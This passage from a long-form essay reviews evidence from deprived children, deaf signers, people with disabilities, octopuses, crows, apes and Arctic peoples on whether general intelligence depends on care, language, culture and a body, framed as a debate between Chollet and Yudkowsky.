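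The advantage from foster care at 18 was clearest in verbal comprehension, at 11 points, and in the speed of simple mental tasks, at about eight. The estimated gains were six points in reasoning with patterns and eight in working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once. Neither of these was statistically significant, but with only 95 people the study could easily have missed a real effect. So the results don't show that foster care improves verbal comprehension but not reasoning.

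To find out how foster care had raised the scores, Humphreys and colleagues used videos of each child with a preferred carer at the ages of two and a half and three and a half. Ratings of the carers' sensitivity and attention statistically accounted for about half of the difference in IQ. The security of the child's attachment to the carer accounted for 71%, though the two shares overlapped a good deal. Height, weight and head size, which might have reflected better food, did not account for a significant part. Foster families also changed the children's schools and neighbourhoods, and the researchers could not rule out that these mattered too.

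The effect of age at placement is less clear. At four and a half, children who had moved to foster care before they were two had average IQ scores of about 85, compared with 78 for those who moved between 24 and 30 months and 72 for those who moved later. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, a review by Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019), puts the cut-off at about 24 months for IQ and 15 months for language, but also reports that the IQ difference between earlier and later placements was gone at 8 and 12. Humphreys and colleagues then found that, when the children were 18, each month's delay in placement was associated with a score about 0.8 points lower, a result of borderline statistical significance. These findings suggest that earlier placement is better, but they don't establish an age after which a child can no longer benefit. Children who moved later had also spent longer in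 the institution, and *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* points out that the effects of age and time spent there are difficult to separate.

A study of Romanian children adopted by British families after the communist government fell in 1989 offers more hope of late recovery. It included 165 deprived children and 52 other adoptees, according to Nelson and colleagues. The deprived children who reached Britain before they were six months old had normal IQs, while those who came later had lower ones. *Do natural experiments have an important future* reports that by adulthood the later arrivals, as a group, still had social, emotional and attention problems but were no longer cognitively impaired. Nelson and colleagues say, however, that severe cognitive impairment persisted in some of the children. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories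 of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* reports that IQ tended to improve more in those who had psychological therapy or special educational help as children. The children were not randomly assigned to families or therapists, so the study can't show why they did better than the children in Bucharest.

IQ is also a narrow measure. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a separate analysis of how the young people in Bucharest managed everyday life, including communication and getting on with others. At nearly 19, the foster-care group functioned on average like people of 15, and the care-as-usual group like people of 12 and a half. However, Nelson and colleagues list the ability to process faces and emotions as apparently undamaged by institutional life. They found that most executive functions, such as controlling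 impulses, gained little from foster care.

The project shows that responsive care in early childhood affects human intelligence, and roughly how much. It does not show what happens without culture, because the staff of the institutions spoke Romanian and the children wore clothes, used spoons and later went to school. The children did not lack general intelligence either. Their average IQ of 65 is very low by human standards, and some were too impaired to take the test, but a person with that score can usually hold a conversation and learn many practical skills. Such a person has a good deal of general intelligence on the definition that Chilson and Schwitzgebel use.

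### Deaf people with little or no language

A deaf child whose family does not sign may have devoted parents, enough food and every chance to watch how other people live, yet take in almost no language. Such cases separate the effects of lacking language from the effects of neglect far better than Genie's does. These children make up their own gestures, which linguists call homesign. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow found that they combine the gestures in consistent orders they could not have copied from their hearing parents.

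Deaf people in Nicaragua rarely met one another until 1977, when a school for special education in Managua began to bring deaf children together. The teachers tried to make them lip-read and speak Spanish, without much success. But the children pooled their gestures in the playground and on the bus, and within a few years they had a common way of signing. Younger children who joined them in the 1980s turned it into a fuller language, now known as Nicaraguan Sign Language. Ann Senghas and two colleagues reported in 2004 that the oldest signers often used one movement to show something rolling downhill, while younger signers more often made one sign for the rolling and another for the descent, which let them reuse each sign in other sentences.

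So children can create a language that nobody taught them. These children still had a culture, which included the school, the bus and the gestures of hearing Nicaraguans. They also needed each other, since deaf people who remained alone with their hearing families kept their homesigns but did not develop anything as rich.

The oldest signers grew up with a simpler language than the younger ones, so researchers could test whether this had affected how they thought. Jennie Pyers and Senghas (2009) used picture stories to test whether signers understood that a person can believe something false. In a typical story, a boy puts away a toy and leaves the room, and someone moves it while he is gone. The participant chooses the picture showing where the boy will look when he returns. Children usually get this right by about age five. The younger signers mostly did too, but the older signers, who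 were adults with jobs and friends, mostly got it wrong. They also used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. Two years later, those who had learned more of these signs had also improved at the stories.

This is good evidence that language helps people reason about beliefs, since the older signers had many more years of experience with other people and still did worse. But the groups were small, and someone who fails a picture test may still notice a friend's mistake in real life. Some experiments suggest that infants expect people to act on false beliefs, though attempts to repeat them have had mixed results.

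Pyers and colleagues (2010) found a similar difference in a spatial task. They hid an object in a small room and turned the participants round until they were disoriented. Younger signers, who had more consistent ways of signing left and right, found the object more reliably than older signers.

Exact number is another ability that seems to depend on language. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) tested four adult homesigners in Nicaragua who had never learned a sign language with words for numbers. They earned and spent money, and they held up fingers to tell people how many things they had seen. They were accurate for one, two or three things. For larger numbers they were only roughly right, and might hold up six fingers for five things or lay out seven counters to match a row of eight. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school did not have this difficulty, so a lack of schooling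 could not explain it. Living in a society full of prices and clocks was not enough to give the homesigners exact numbers. They apparently needed to learn to count, which most of us do by reciting a list of words long before we understand what the words mean.

The homesigners could recognise small numbers exactly, estimate larger ones, earn a living and take part in family life. The oldest Nicaraguan signers could do all that and also converse with one another. Both groups lacked particular skills, but they do not appear to have lacked intelligence in general. One of those skills, reasoning about beliefs, could still improve in adulthood.

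### Two readings of the evidence

Chollet drew a much stronger conclusion from children who grew up outside human society. He argued that intelligence lies largely in culture, and that the brain contributes much less than people suppose. In the essay Yudkowsky answered, Chollet wrote that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape", and that such children could no longer acquire language or human behaviour after they returned to society.

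Yudkowsky replied, as noted earlier, that such children show how humans are built, not what minds require. The biology behind this reply can help test it. In 1987 the neuroscientist William Greenough and two colleagues distinguished two ways in which experience shapes a brain. In experience-expectant development, which gives us depth perception, the brain produces more connections than it will keep, usually at a set age, and input that every member of the species normally gets determines which ones survive. In experience-dependent development, which lets someone learn the streets of Managua, the brain forms new connections in response to things that only some individuals encounter, and it can do this throughout life.

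Vision provides the clearest evidence for the first kind. Nelson and colleagues describe how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one or both eyes of young cats and monkeys. When only one eye was open, it took over areas of the visual cortex that the closed eye would normally have used, and the closed eye still saw badly after it was reopened. The same treatment had little effect on adult cats. Closing both eyes damaged the cortex less than Hubel and Wiesel had expected from the results with one, so the harm came partly from competition between the eyes and only partly from a lack of information.

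Real animals have something like the retinal patterns that Yudkowsky imagined as a substitute for early light. In 1991 Markus Meister, Carla Shatz and two colleagues recorded waves of activity that spread across the retinas of young animals before they could see. Later experiments showed that disrupting these waves makes the wiring of the visual system less precise. In 2021 Xinxin Ge and colleagues reported that shortly before mice open their eyes, the waves tend to move in the same direction that images will later move across the retina when the mouse runs forward. An animal can supply itself with some of the experience it needs. But these patterns are very simple, and nobody has found anything similar that supplies a vocabulary.

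Chollet and Yudkowsky's readings predict different outcomes when the missing input arrives late. If culture mainly provides knowledge and techniques, an adult who missed them should be able to learn them, as adults can learn to read. If the brain needs a certain input at a certain age to finish developing, supplying it later should help much less. Some of the older Nicaraguan signers got better at reasoning about false beliefs as adults, which suggests that this ability is learned. Grammar seems more likely to have an age limit. Genie's case suggests this, and better evidence from deaf people who first learn to sign as adults tends to confirm it.

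This means that Chollet's own description of feral children fits Yudkowsky's reading better than his. If the intelligence they lacked was in the culture, they should have been able to acquire it when they returned. Chollet could reasonably reply that absorbing a culture takes an entire childhood, which nobody can repeat. But that reply makes the human brain's developmental timetable essential to the explanation, and another kind of mind might not have that timetable.

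The readings also differ on how much information the input must contain. A little of almost any ordinary light is enough for a kitten's visual cortex, which suggests that the genes supply most of the design. The children in Managua likewise received only fragments of language and developed a full one. The homesigners, by contrast, saw other people use exact numbers every day but did not acquire them. Somebody had to invent counting, and children learn it from people who already know it. On this evidence, Yudkowsky is right about much of language and Chollet is right about exact number, so a theory that places human intelligence entirely in the brain or entirely in the culture is wrong.

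It is harder to tell which side the Bucharest results support. An IQ score combines abilities that may develop in different ways, and the children got better care, more conversation and probably better schools all at once. The gap that remained at 18 might mean the children had missed something at the age when they needed it, or that they had learned less in their first years and never caught up.

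Even if every human ability worked like counting, it would not follow that every mind has the same needs. A programmer can build the ability to count into a machine that has had no schooling. In the reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky similarly accepts that any learner needs some experience, but says that another kind of mind might need three days of it where a human needs three decades. The Romanian studies measure in months how much early care matters to a human child, and those figures have no obvious bearing on a learner with a different design.

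### Growing up without hands or movement

Some theories hold that we understand what other people do by silently imitating it. On this view, when you watch someone reach for a cup, the parts of your brain that would control your own reach rehearse the movement, which is how you recognize what the person is doing. Like Lakoff and Johnson's theory, these theories explain understanding by what one's own body can do.

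Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) tested the idea that people perceive others' movements by simulating them with their own bodies. Their participants were born with no arms or very short ones, so they had no arm movements of their own to rehearse. In eight experiments, they had to recognise, predict or remember arm and hand movements. Their results varied somewhat, but they did as well as people with ordinary arms. People tend to see a moving arm as slightly further along than it is, unless that position would be awkward for a real arm. Researchers had attributed this pattern to simulation, but these participants showed it too.

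This is strong evidence against the claim that one needs arms to understand what arms do, but weaker evidence against embodiment in general. The participants had moved about and handled things in other ways, often with their feet, and had watched other people's arms all their lives. A defender of embodiment could say that the participants simulated arm movements with a different part of the body, but would then have to explain how using their feet gave them such precise knowledge of which movements are awkward for an elbow.

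Children with spinal muscular atrophy have lost much more movement. This inherited disease kills the nerve cells that control the muscles but leaves the senses and most of the brain intact. Without treatment, children with type 1 never sit up by themselves, and children with type 2 can sit but never walk unaided. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues (2002) compared 96 children and teenagers with various forms of the disease with their healthy siblings and with other healthy children. They found no general loss of intelligence. The teenagers with the disease did better than the others on verbal tests, and the researchers suggested that they might have developed their knowledge to make up for what they could not do physically.

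In one task, muscle weakness may have helped children with spinal muscular atrophy. James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer (2003) showed two-and-a-half-year-olds a toy that passed under a row of three cloths and stayed under the middle one. Healthy children often reached for the last cloth, although they had enough information to choose correctly. Children with spinal muscular atrophy made this mistake less often. Rivière and Lécuyer suspected that healthy children reached too quickly. In a later study, they attached small weights to healthy children's arms, and these children also did better.

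These results cover the most extreme cases less well. A child with type 1 may be unable to point or speak, so researchers have to rely on eye movements. Graziela Polido and colleagues (2017) used this method with a small group of these children, who made more mistakes than healthy children when matching pictures. Immobility might have affected their thinking, but such children have often spent long periods on ventilators and had fewer chances to play and talk. The disease may also affect the brain directly when it is this severe.

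There is also evidence that moving around affects when infants learn certain skills. Joseph Campos and colleagues (2009) followed a small group of infants with spina bifida, a defect of the spine that often delays crawling. The infants were poor at finding hidden objects and at following an adult's pointing finger until they began to move around by themselves. Crawling seems to be a good way to learn where things are, but it can't be the only way, since many children with spinal muscular atrophy never crawl but develop normal intelligence. They may learn the same things later, by watching or from being carried and pushed about.

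### What people blind from birth know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought that nobody could get an idea of scarlet without seeing it, just as nobody could taste a pineapple by hearing about one. If he was right, someone blind from birth should know very little about how things look, beyond a few memorised phrases.

Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults who were blind from birth, and two groups of sighted adults, to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people largely agreed on everything except colour. Few of the blind participants could have learned these things by touch, since most people never touch animals such as hippopotamuses.

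Kim, Elli and Bedny concluded that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and how it lives. Someone who knows that a creature is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that it is pink. The results do not fit very well with the idea that blind people remembered what sighted people had told them. Colour is the easiest of these features to put into words, and people often mention that elephants are grey. If blind people had relied on descriptions, they should have known most about colour, but they knew least about it.

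Kim, Bedny and two colleagues (2021) later found that blind people also understand how colour works. Blind and sighted participants heard about unfamiliar objects on a remote island and made similar guesses about whether two objects of the same kind would share a colour. Both groups thought this was more likely for natural things such as gems, and for artefacts whose colour serves a purpose, than for things like cars. The blind participants could explain why a particular thing had its colour, even if they did not know what the colour was.

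This is a problem for the idea that concepts have to come through the sense to which they apply. It also supports the view that a system can learn about the world from language, though less than it may seem. The blind participants already knew about shape from touching thousands of objects, and they had met plenty of dogs and cats. They used language to extend this knowledge of space and living things, which doesn't show that a system could build it from words alone.

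### What all of them still had

Every person in these studies had a body, some working senses and other people who knew things. The children who could not walk could see and hear, and most of them could talk. The blind participants could touch things and use language, and the homesigners could see and handle things. Helen Keller, Turing's example, could see and hear until she was about nineteen months old. One can't infer from these cases that intelligence would develop in someone who lacked all of these things at once. People often made up for one loss by relying on their other abilities and on other people. Blind people learn from the words of those who see, and a child who can't move relies on a carer to bring things within view.

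In human beings, missing limbs or sight probably does much less harm to intelligence than missing care or language. The comparison is not fair, though, because a child with no arms or no sight often gets extra help, while a neglected child loses conversation, play and protection together.

Yudkowsky's argument about the visual cortex also applies to the people who did well. Success without arms, like failure without care, may only reflect how human brains are built. People born without limbs descend from ancestors who had limbs for hundreds of millions of years, and may have inherited something about how bodies work through their genes. In 2000, Peter Brugger and colleagues described a woman who was born without forearms or legs but vividly felt that she had them. If her brain held a model of limbs she had never had, then people like her do not show how well a mind could do if neither it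 nor its ancestors had ever had a body.

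## Intelligence in other animals

Animals differ greatly in how much they learn from one another and how long they take to grow up, so comparing species can help with the questions about culture and childhood. It can't show whether intelligence needs a body, because every animal has a body and so did its ancestors. The same problem arises with people born without limbs, because their brains still evolved in animals with limbs.

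How much a species adds to the evidence from humans depends on what it inherited from our common ancestor. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees probably lived in groups and cared for its young for years. If chimpanzees are clever and also have long childhoods, they may have inherited both traits from that ancestor, so the combination is weak evidence about whether one requires the other. Octopuses are more useful because they are much more distantly related to us. They are cephalopods, a branch of the molluscs that includes squid and cuttlefish, and our last common ancestor with them lived more than 500 million years ago. It was probably a small worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system.

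Complex brains evolved separately in cephalopods and vertebrates. Birds and mammals had a common ancestor with a brain, but the regions behind their most flexible behaviour grew large after the two lineages split, and those regions are structured differently. Biologists call it convergent evolution when separate lineages evolve similar traits in this way.

These cases are not fully independent, since all three groups inherited neurons and evolved on the same planet. None has the breadth of human ability, but we can use them to test claims about flexible problem-solving, which is a large part of general intelligence. A single clear exception would refute the claim that such problem-solving always requires company or a childhood. The observation selection effect also matters less here, because we could have existed on a planet without clever octopuses.

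### What octopuses can do

*Grow Smart and Die Young* (Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) describes how an octopus may open a clam by pulling the shell apart, or by drilling a hole and injecting a toxin that paralyses the animal inside. The octopus chooses its method according to the size and species of the prey, and its drilling seems to improve with practice. In laboratories, octopuses have taken the lids off jars, opened boxes they could not see into, and worked L-shaped food containers out of crevices whichever way the containers were turned.

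Some octopus species use tools. Several block the entrance of their den with stones, and the veined octopus carries coconut shells across the seabed and assembles them into a shelter. This looks like planning, because carrying the shells is awkward and brings no immediate benefit, but Amodio and colleagues point out that an octopus might carry them only because it associates them with an earlier escape from a predator. They add that researchers have rarely tested the mental processes behind such behaviour, and that simple processes can produce flexible results. Ponte, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022), in *Cephalopod Behavior*, rate these animals' abilities very highly but warn that observers sometimes misread the animals by treating them as human. There is good evidence that octopuses solve a variety of problems, but the evidence about how they do it is much weaker.

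An octopus has about 500 million neurons, a number more typical of vertebrates such as dogs. Carls-Diamante (2022) explains in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* that about three-fifths of them are in the arms and only 45 to 50 million are in the central brain. About 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the arms and the lobes that process vision. That is very few for so many neurons, so the arms must control many of their own movements. A severed arm can go on gripping whatever touches its suckers for up to three hours. The octopus is a good example of a body doing work that a human brain does centrally, but it doesn't show that intelligence needs a body to do that work.

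### Short lives without parents

Two well-known theories make octopus intelligence hard to explain. According to the first, intelligence evolved because animals in groups have to compete with, cooperate with and learn from their companions. The second links intelligence to slow growth. A large brain takes a lot of energy to grow and run, so it is worth having only if the animal lives long enough to use what it learns, and a clever animal may in turn live longer by avoiding danger. Apes, dolphins, elephants, crows and parrots fit both theories fairly well because they care for their young, form lasting bonds and live for decades.

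Most octopuses, squid and cuttlefish live between six months and two years. They form no lasting bonds, and many breed only once. An octopus mother guards her eggs but usually dies around the time they hatch, so her young have no one to protect or teach them. They start small and have to grow, but they have little else in common with a human child.

Amodio and colleagues suggest that cephalopods are intelligent and short-lived because their ancestors lost their shells. About 530 million years ago, the snail-like ancestors of cephalopods began to use their shells for buoyancy, and a centralised brain seems to have appeared around the same time. About 275 million years ago, some of their descendants lost the external shell. They could now move into many new habitats, where food was harder to find, but they were also much easier for predators to eat. Natural selection therefore favoured camouflage,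 quick decisions and varied ways of hunting. It did not favour a long life, because an animal that will probably die soon does best to breed early.

The nautilus supports part of this account, since it kept its external shell, lives for up to 20 years and breeds several times. Sea slugs and their relatives fit it less well, because several groups of them also lost their shells and evolved short lives but never developed large brains. Amodio and colleagues reply that cephalopods, unlike sea slugs, already had a fairly complex brain when they lost the shell. That may be right, but it explains one lineage after the fact, and there is no second group of clever molluscs on which to test it. The evidence against the two theories is more secure than the explanation offered in their place. Even if losing the shell had nothing to do with its intelligence, the octopus would still be a flexible problem-solver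 with a short life and no upbringing.

A long life may not by itself favor learning from others. Deffner and McElreath (2020), in *The importance of life history and population regulation*, simulated animals that learn once, when young, either by copying a random adult or by working something out alone at some risk to their survival. The longer-lived animals relied more on learning alone, because they had more years to benefit from taking the risk and because the environment was more likely to have changed since the adults around them had learned. The effect largely disappeared when the risk was very small. Real long-lived animals, however, tend to learn more from others, and Deffner and McElreath suspect that a better model would have to let knowledge build up over generations and let animals choose when to copy.

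### A comparison of 79 species

Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, compared species of octopus and other cephalopods to test a prediction from a mathematical model of brain evolution. The model assumes that a larger brain uses more energy but holds more useful knowledge, which an animal can get either from others or by trial and error. In most of the simulations, animals learned mainly by themselves, but they could still evolve large brains if their surroundings offered enough food to those that learned how to get it. A short youth also suited them, because they had no stock of other animals' discoveries to absorb.

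If cephalopods are like these simulated animals, species in richer and more complex habitats should have larger brains, and species that live in groups should not. Basava and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and read 3,933 papers. They found usable measurements of adult brains for 79 of the roughly 820 cephalopod species. Their analysis accounted for body length and how closely the species are related, since species that inherited a large brain from the same ancestor are not separate cases.

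| Comparison | Difference in brain size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Species of the seafloor, against species of open water | +0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Greater minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Greater maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Gregarious species, against solitary ones | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |

The differences are in standard deviations of log brain volume, and the figures for depth are for a one-standard-deviation increase in depth. Seafloor species had clearly larger brains for their body length, as did species that live in shallow water, where there is more light and food. The estimate for gregarious species is negative, but its interval includes zero, so the data don't show that living in groups makes brains smaller, though they make it unlikely that it makes them much larger.

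This comparison is a weaker test of the social theory than the paper's title suggests. The gregarious species were squid and their relatives, which swim in schools, and none were octopuses. Unlike a chimpanzee, a squid in a school doesn't have to remember who its allies are. Hardly any cephalopods form bonds of the kind the theory is about, so the comparison shows that brains can become large without such bonds, but it can't show whether the bonds would enlarge a brain.

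The word "explain" in the title is also too strong, and Basava and colleagues say they do not interpret their findings as causal. Rich habitats may have favoured larger brains, but animals with larger brains may have been better at moving into rich habitats, or some other trait may have been associated with both. The study used habitat and depth as proxies for food supply, which it did not measure directly.

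Brain size is a poor measure of intelligence, especially in an octopus. Basava and colleagues measured the central nervous system and the optic lobes, but not the arms, which contain three-fifths of an octopus's neurons. For most species, they had measurements from only one animal. They measured body size by the length of the mantle, the part that holds the organs, which also leaves out the arms. An octopus may therefore count as smaller than a squid of the same weight, which could make its brain look large for its body. Brains of the same volume can also contain different numbers of neurons. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that large parrots and members of the crow family have at least as many neurons in the forebrain as some monkeys with much larger brains.

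### How solitary octopuses are

Octopuses got their reputation for living alone partly because people had spent little time watching them. Amodio and colleagues mention populations in which octopuses occupy dens close together for long periods and meet often. Mated pairs of the larger Pacific striped octopus have shared a den and food.

In *Social tolerance in Octopus laqueus*, Edsinger, Pnini and colleagues (2020) studied a small species from Okinawa whose members often live within a few metres of one another. They put six octopuses in each tank, with clay pots for dens. With two pots, about five of the six shared a pot on a typical day, and the animals almost never attacked or ate each other. With six pots, only about one animal shared in one tank and about three in another. The researchers concluded that these octopuses prefer to be alone, but would rather share a den than go without one.

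Tolerating neighbours does not show that octopuses learn from them, but there is some evidence that they can. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported that octopuses that had watched a trained octopus attack one of two coloured balls usually attacked the same one. Other researchers questioned the result, and it is unclear how often a wild octopus would have the opportunity to learn this way. These findings make it unsafe to say that octopuses have no social life. But nobody has found an octopus that grew up with a parent or depended on others for its skills, so octopuses remain a good example of intelligence with little social learning.

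### Crows without tutors

New Caledonian crows use twigs to get food out of holes. Young crows in the wild watch their parents do this and then use the same twigs, so they might learn it by watching. To test this, Kenward, Rutz and colleagues hand-reared four chicks in Oxford (*Development of tool use in New Caledonian crows*, 2006). Two chicks, Uék and Nalik, regularly saw their human foster parent pull meat out of a hole with a twig. He placed the meat beside the hole for the other two, Oiseau and Corbeau, and never touched a twig in front of them.

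All four chicks could get food out of crevices with sticks by the age of 79 days, according to the University of Oxford's *Natural-born tool makers*. Before they first got food this way, they made probing movements with no hole to probe, then spent weeks inserting twigs without reward, so the skill did not come from sudden insight. Kenward and colleagues suggest that the birds may inherit a tendency to enjoy certain actions, such as putting one thing inside another, and learn the rest through play. Evolution would then take the place of a teacher, at least for this skill.

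The lessons still had an effect. The tutored birds carried twigs more than twice as often as the others, and they preferred to handle objects their foster parent had handled. There were only four birds, two of them brothers, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

Corbeau also cut a working tool from a pandanus leaf less than three hours after he first saw the plant. It was a crude strip without the stepped edge that wild adults cut in some regions. The finer designs may depend on learning from parents. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in-between* (2025) reports that captive adults that had never made stepped tools did not make them when researchers gave them the leaves, although they were already good with sticks. Young wild crows take a year or more to make such tools as well as adults do. Kenward and colleagues add that the regional differences in design could be genetic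 rather than cultural.

Crows are a less extreme case than octopuses. The Oxford chicks had a protected childhood but no tutor in the use of twigs. People fed them by hand every hour and a half and played with them, and their aviary was full of twigs and baited holes. An inherited knack for using twigs is also quite narrow. In 2002 a captive crow called Betty became famous for bending a piece of wire into a hook, which seemed to be an original solution to a new problem. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) then described field experiments in which wild crows bent their tools too. Betty may have understood what she was doing, but it no longer seems that she must have invented the technique.

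A task in which crows have to drop stones into a tube of water to bring floating food within reach provides better evidence of flexibility. In *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types* (Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues, 2011), the crows did not think of this by themselves, but they learned it quickly. Some rejected useless objects before seeing what these did to the water level. But the birds came from the wild and had presumably grown up with their parents, so the experiment doesn't show what an untutored crow could do.

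### Apes raised among humans

Researchers have given apes something like a human upbringing. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took in a young chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son, Donald. Gua was at first better than Donald at responding to spoken requests, but she never learned to speak. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki, who could say about four words after years of training.

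Speech is a poor test, because apes have little control over their voices. The bonobo Kanzi did much better with a keyboard of symbols. He began to use it as an infant, while Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues were trying to teach his adoptive mother. In 1993 they reported that Kanzi, at age eight, had correctly carried out 72% of 660 spoken requests, many of them for odd things that nobody had asked him to do before. A two-year-old girl managed 66%. In another study that year, Michael Tomasello, Savage-Rumbaugh and Ann Kruger found that a few apes raised among people copied new actions with objects about as well as young children, and much better than apes raised by their own mothers.

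Upbringing evidently affects what an ape can learn, and human company brings out abilities that may not appear otherwise. But no ape has gone on to learn what a human child learns in the next few years. Kanzi usually combined only two or three symbols at a time. Chollet's emphasis on culture over the brain has trouble explaining why Gua and Donald grew up in the same house but soon developed differently. The evidence is limited because the studies involved very few animals, and a household designed for human babies may be a poor place for an ape to learn. Still, it suggests that a learner gains little from human culture if it can't absorb most of it.

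### The same tests for children and apes

A child may simply be cleverer than an ape, or may have a particular talent for learning from other people. To test which, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tests included tracking a hidden reward when its container moved, choosing the larger of two amounts and using a stick to reach something. The social tests included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and understanding what a person was trying to do. The scores are average percentages of correct responses.

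| Group | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

In one of the social tests, a person showed how to open a plastic tube with something inside. The children generally copied the method, while the apes tended to ignore it and try to bite or break the tube open. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special set of social skills that appears early and lets them take in their group's knowledge, and not just more general intelligence than apes. Tomasello (2007), who also worked on the study, argued elsewhere that human thinking differs because people can learn through others and collaborate with them, not because each person has more brainpower.

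The equal scores on the physical tests don't show that human and chimpanzee brains are equally good at physical problems. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes a statement from the journal *Science* that the researchers chose children of an age at which their physical skills are about the same as a chimpanzee's. Many of the apes were adults, and ten-year-old children would have done far better than any of them. The study does show that children are well ahead of the apes in social skills when their physical skills are about equal.

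Frans de Waal and three other primatologists objected in 2008 that the comparison was unfair even on the social tests. Humans tested both the children and the apes, so only the apes had to read the gestures of another species. The children also usually had a parent nearby. In some experiments, chimpanzees copy other chimpanzees quite well. Humans also gave the physical tests, and the chimpanzees did as well as the children on those, so the apes were evidently not too frightened or confused to cooperate. But a tester from an unfamiliar species is a bigger obstacle when the apes have to interpret what the tester is doing.

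The children had also spent two and a half years in a human culture, learning from adults who pointed at things and showed them how to use toys. The apes lived in sanctuaries, and many were orphans. In 2011, Jamie Russell and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving similar tests to apes raised in a rich human environment with a lot of communication. These apes did better than apes with an ordinary laboratory or zoo upbringing, especially on communication, and scored close to the children in the 2007 study. Only a handful of apes had been raised this way, but the result suggests that much of the gap was due to upbringing.

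MacLean (2016) distinguishes the question of how cumulative culture has changed what our species can do collectively from the question of how humans became so good at culture in the first place. Herrmann and colleagues wanted to answer the second, but by the age of two and a half, a child's inherited talents and experience are already mixed. Their results fit both the idea that children are born ready to learn from others and the idea that they become good at it because people start teaching them almost from birth. Both are probably true to some extent.

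### Breadth and culture

Octopuses are strong evidence that flexible problem-solving can evolve with little social learning and without the care and teaching of a human childhood. If general intelligence always requires social learning or a childhood like ours, it must be because general intelligence involves more breadth or depth than solving a variety of new problems. Humans have far greater breadth than any other animal, and no known species has come close to it without cumulative culture. A few other species, possibly including chimpanzees and bees, have simple forms of cumulative culture but nothing like human abilities.

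Other animals help a little in estimating q, the chance that a species as intelligent as ours would have culture even if it could do without. Learning from others is common among clever vertebrates, so q may be high for social learning in general, and the fact that humans learn socially is only weak evidence that intelligence requires it. Cumulative culture on the human scale has appeared only once, and the model that Basava and colleagues tested produces an extreme reliance on social learning only under a narrow range of conditions. Both facts suggest that q is low for cumulative culture, which would make the human case fairly strong evidence that intelligence like ours requires it.

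But none of these animals is as intelligent as humans. A species with human-level intelligence might find it easy to build up knowledge over generations whether it needed to or not, in which case q would be high after all.

It is also hard to tell what keeps other animals from developing intelligence as broad as ours. An octopus that dies at eighteen months has little time to master many skills, however fast it learns, and its discoveries die with it. A longer life would give it more time to learn, and culture would let it pass on what it discovered. Chimpanzees live for decades, have devoted mothers and learn from one another, but their brains are about a third the size of ours and they have no language. Humans differ from each of these animals in several ways at once, so the comparison can't isolate the contribution of culture.

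## How far human ability depends on accumulated culture

Comparisons between human groups isolate the effect of culture better than comparisons between species, because people everywhere have much the same brains but inherit very different knowledge. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) use such comparisons to argue that humans owe their success mainly to what they learn from earlier generations. They think nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat, though they accept that the average person is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee.

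Their main example is King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. To survive there, you need clothes made of caribou skins, preferably from animals killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. You need a snow house with an entrance tunnel below floor level to keep the heat in and, because there are no trees to burn, a stone lamp that runs on seal fat. To get the fat, you have to know that seals keep breathing holes in the ice, and be able to make a harpoon and wait beside a hole in the dark. The Netsilik Inuit knew all this and much more.

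### Explorers and lost tools

In 1845 the British explorer Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage with two well-equipped ships and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island. According to Boyd in *Culture*, all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He asked the Netsilik Inuit to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dogs, and he and his crew survived.

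Boyd and colleagues infer that intelligence was not enough to save Franklin's men, who had two years to use it. The comparison with Amundsen is not entirely fair, because he had only six companions to feed. The Netsilik also lived in small groups, and 129 of them camping together might have gone hungry too. Franklin's men also had a culture of their own, including the ability to read, navigate and repair a ship. Their deaths therefore show the value of local knowledge, not what people can do without any culture.

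The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better case, because they had lived in the Arctic all their lives. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older people, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their belongings. The group no longer had kayaks, bows and arrows, or the three-pronged fishing spears that other Inuit used. They remembered these tools but could not make them, even though the streams were full of fish. Around 1862 some Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. Forty years was evidently too short for a small group to reinvent the kayak, even when they knew what they wanted to make.

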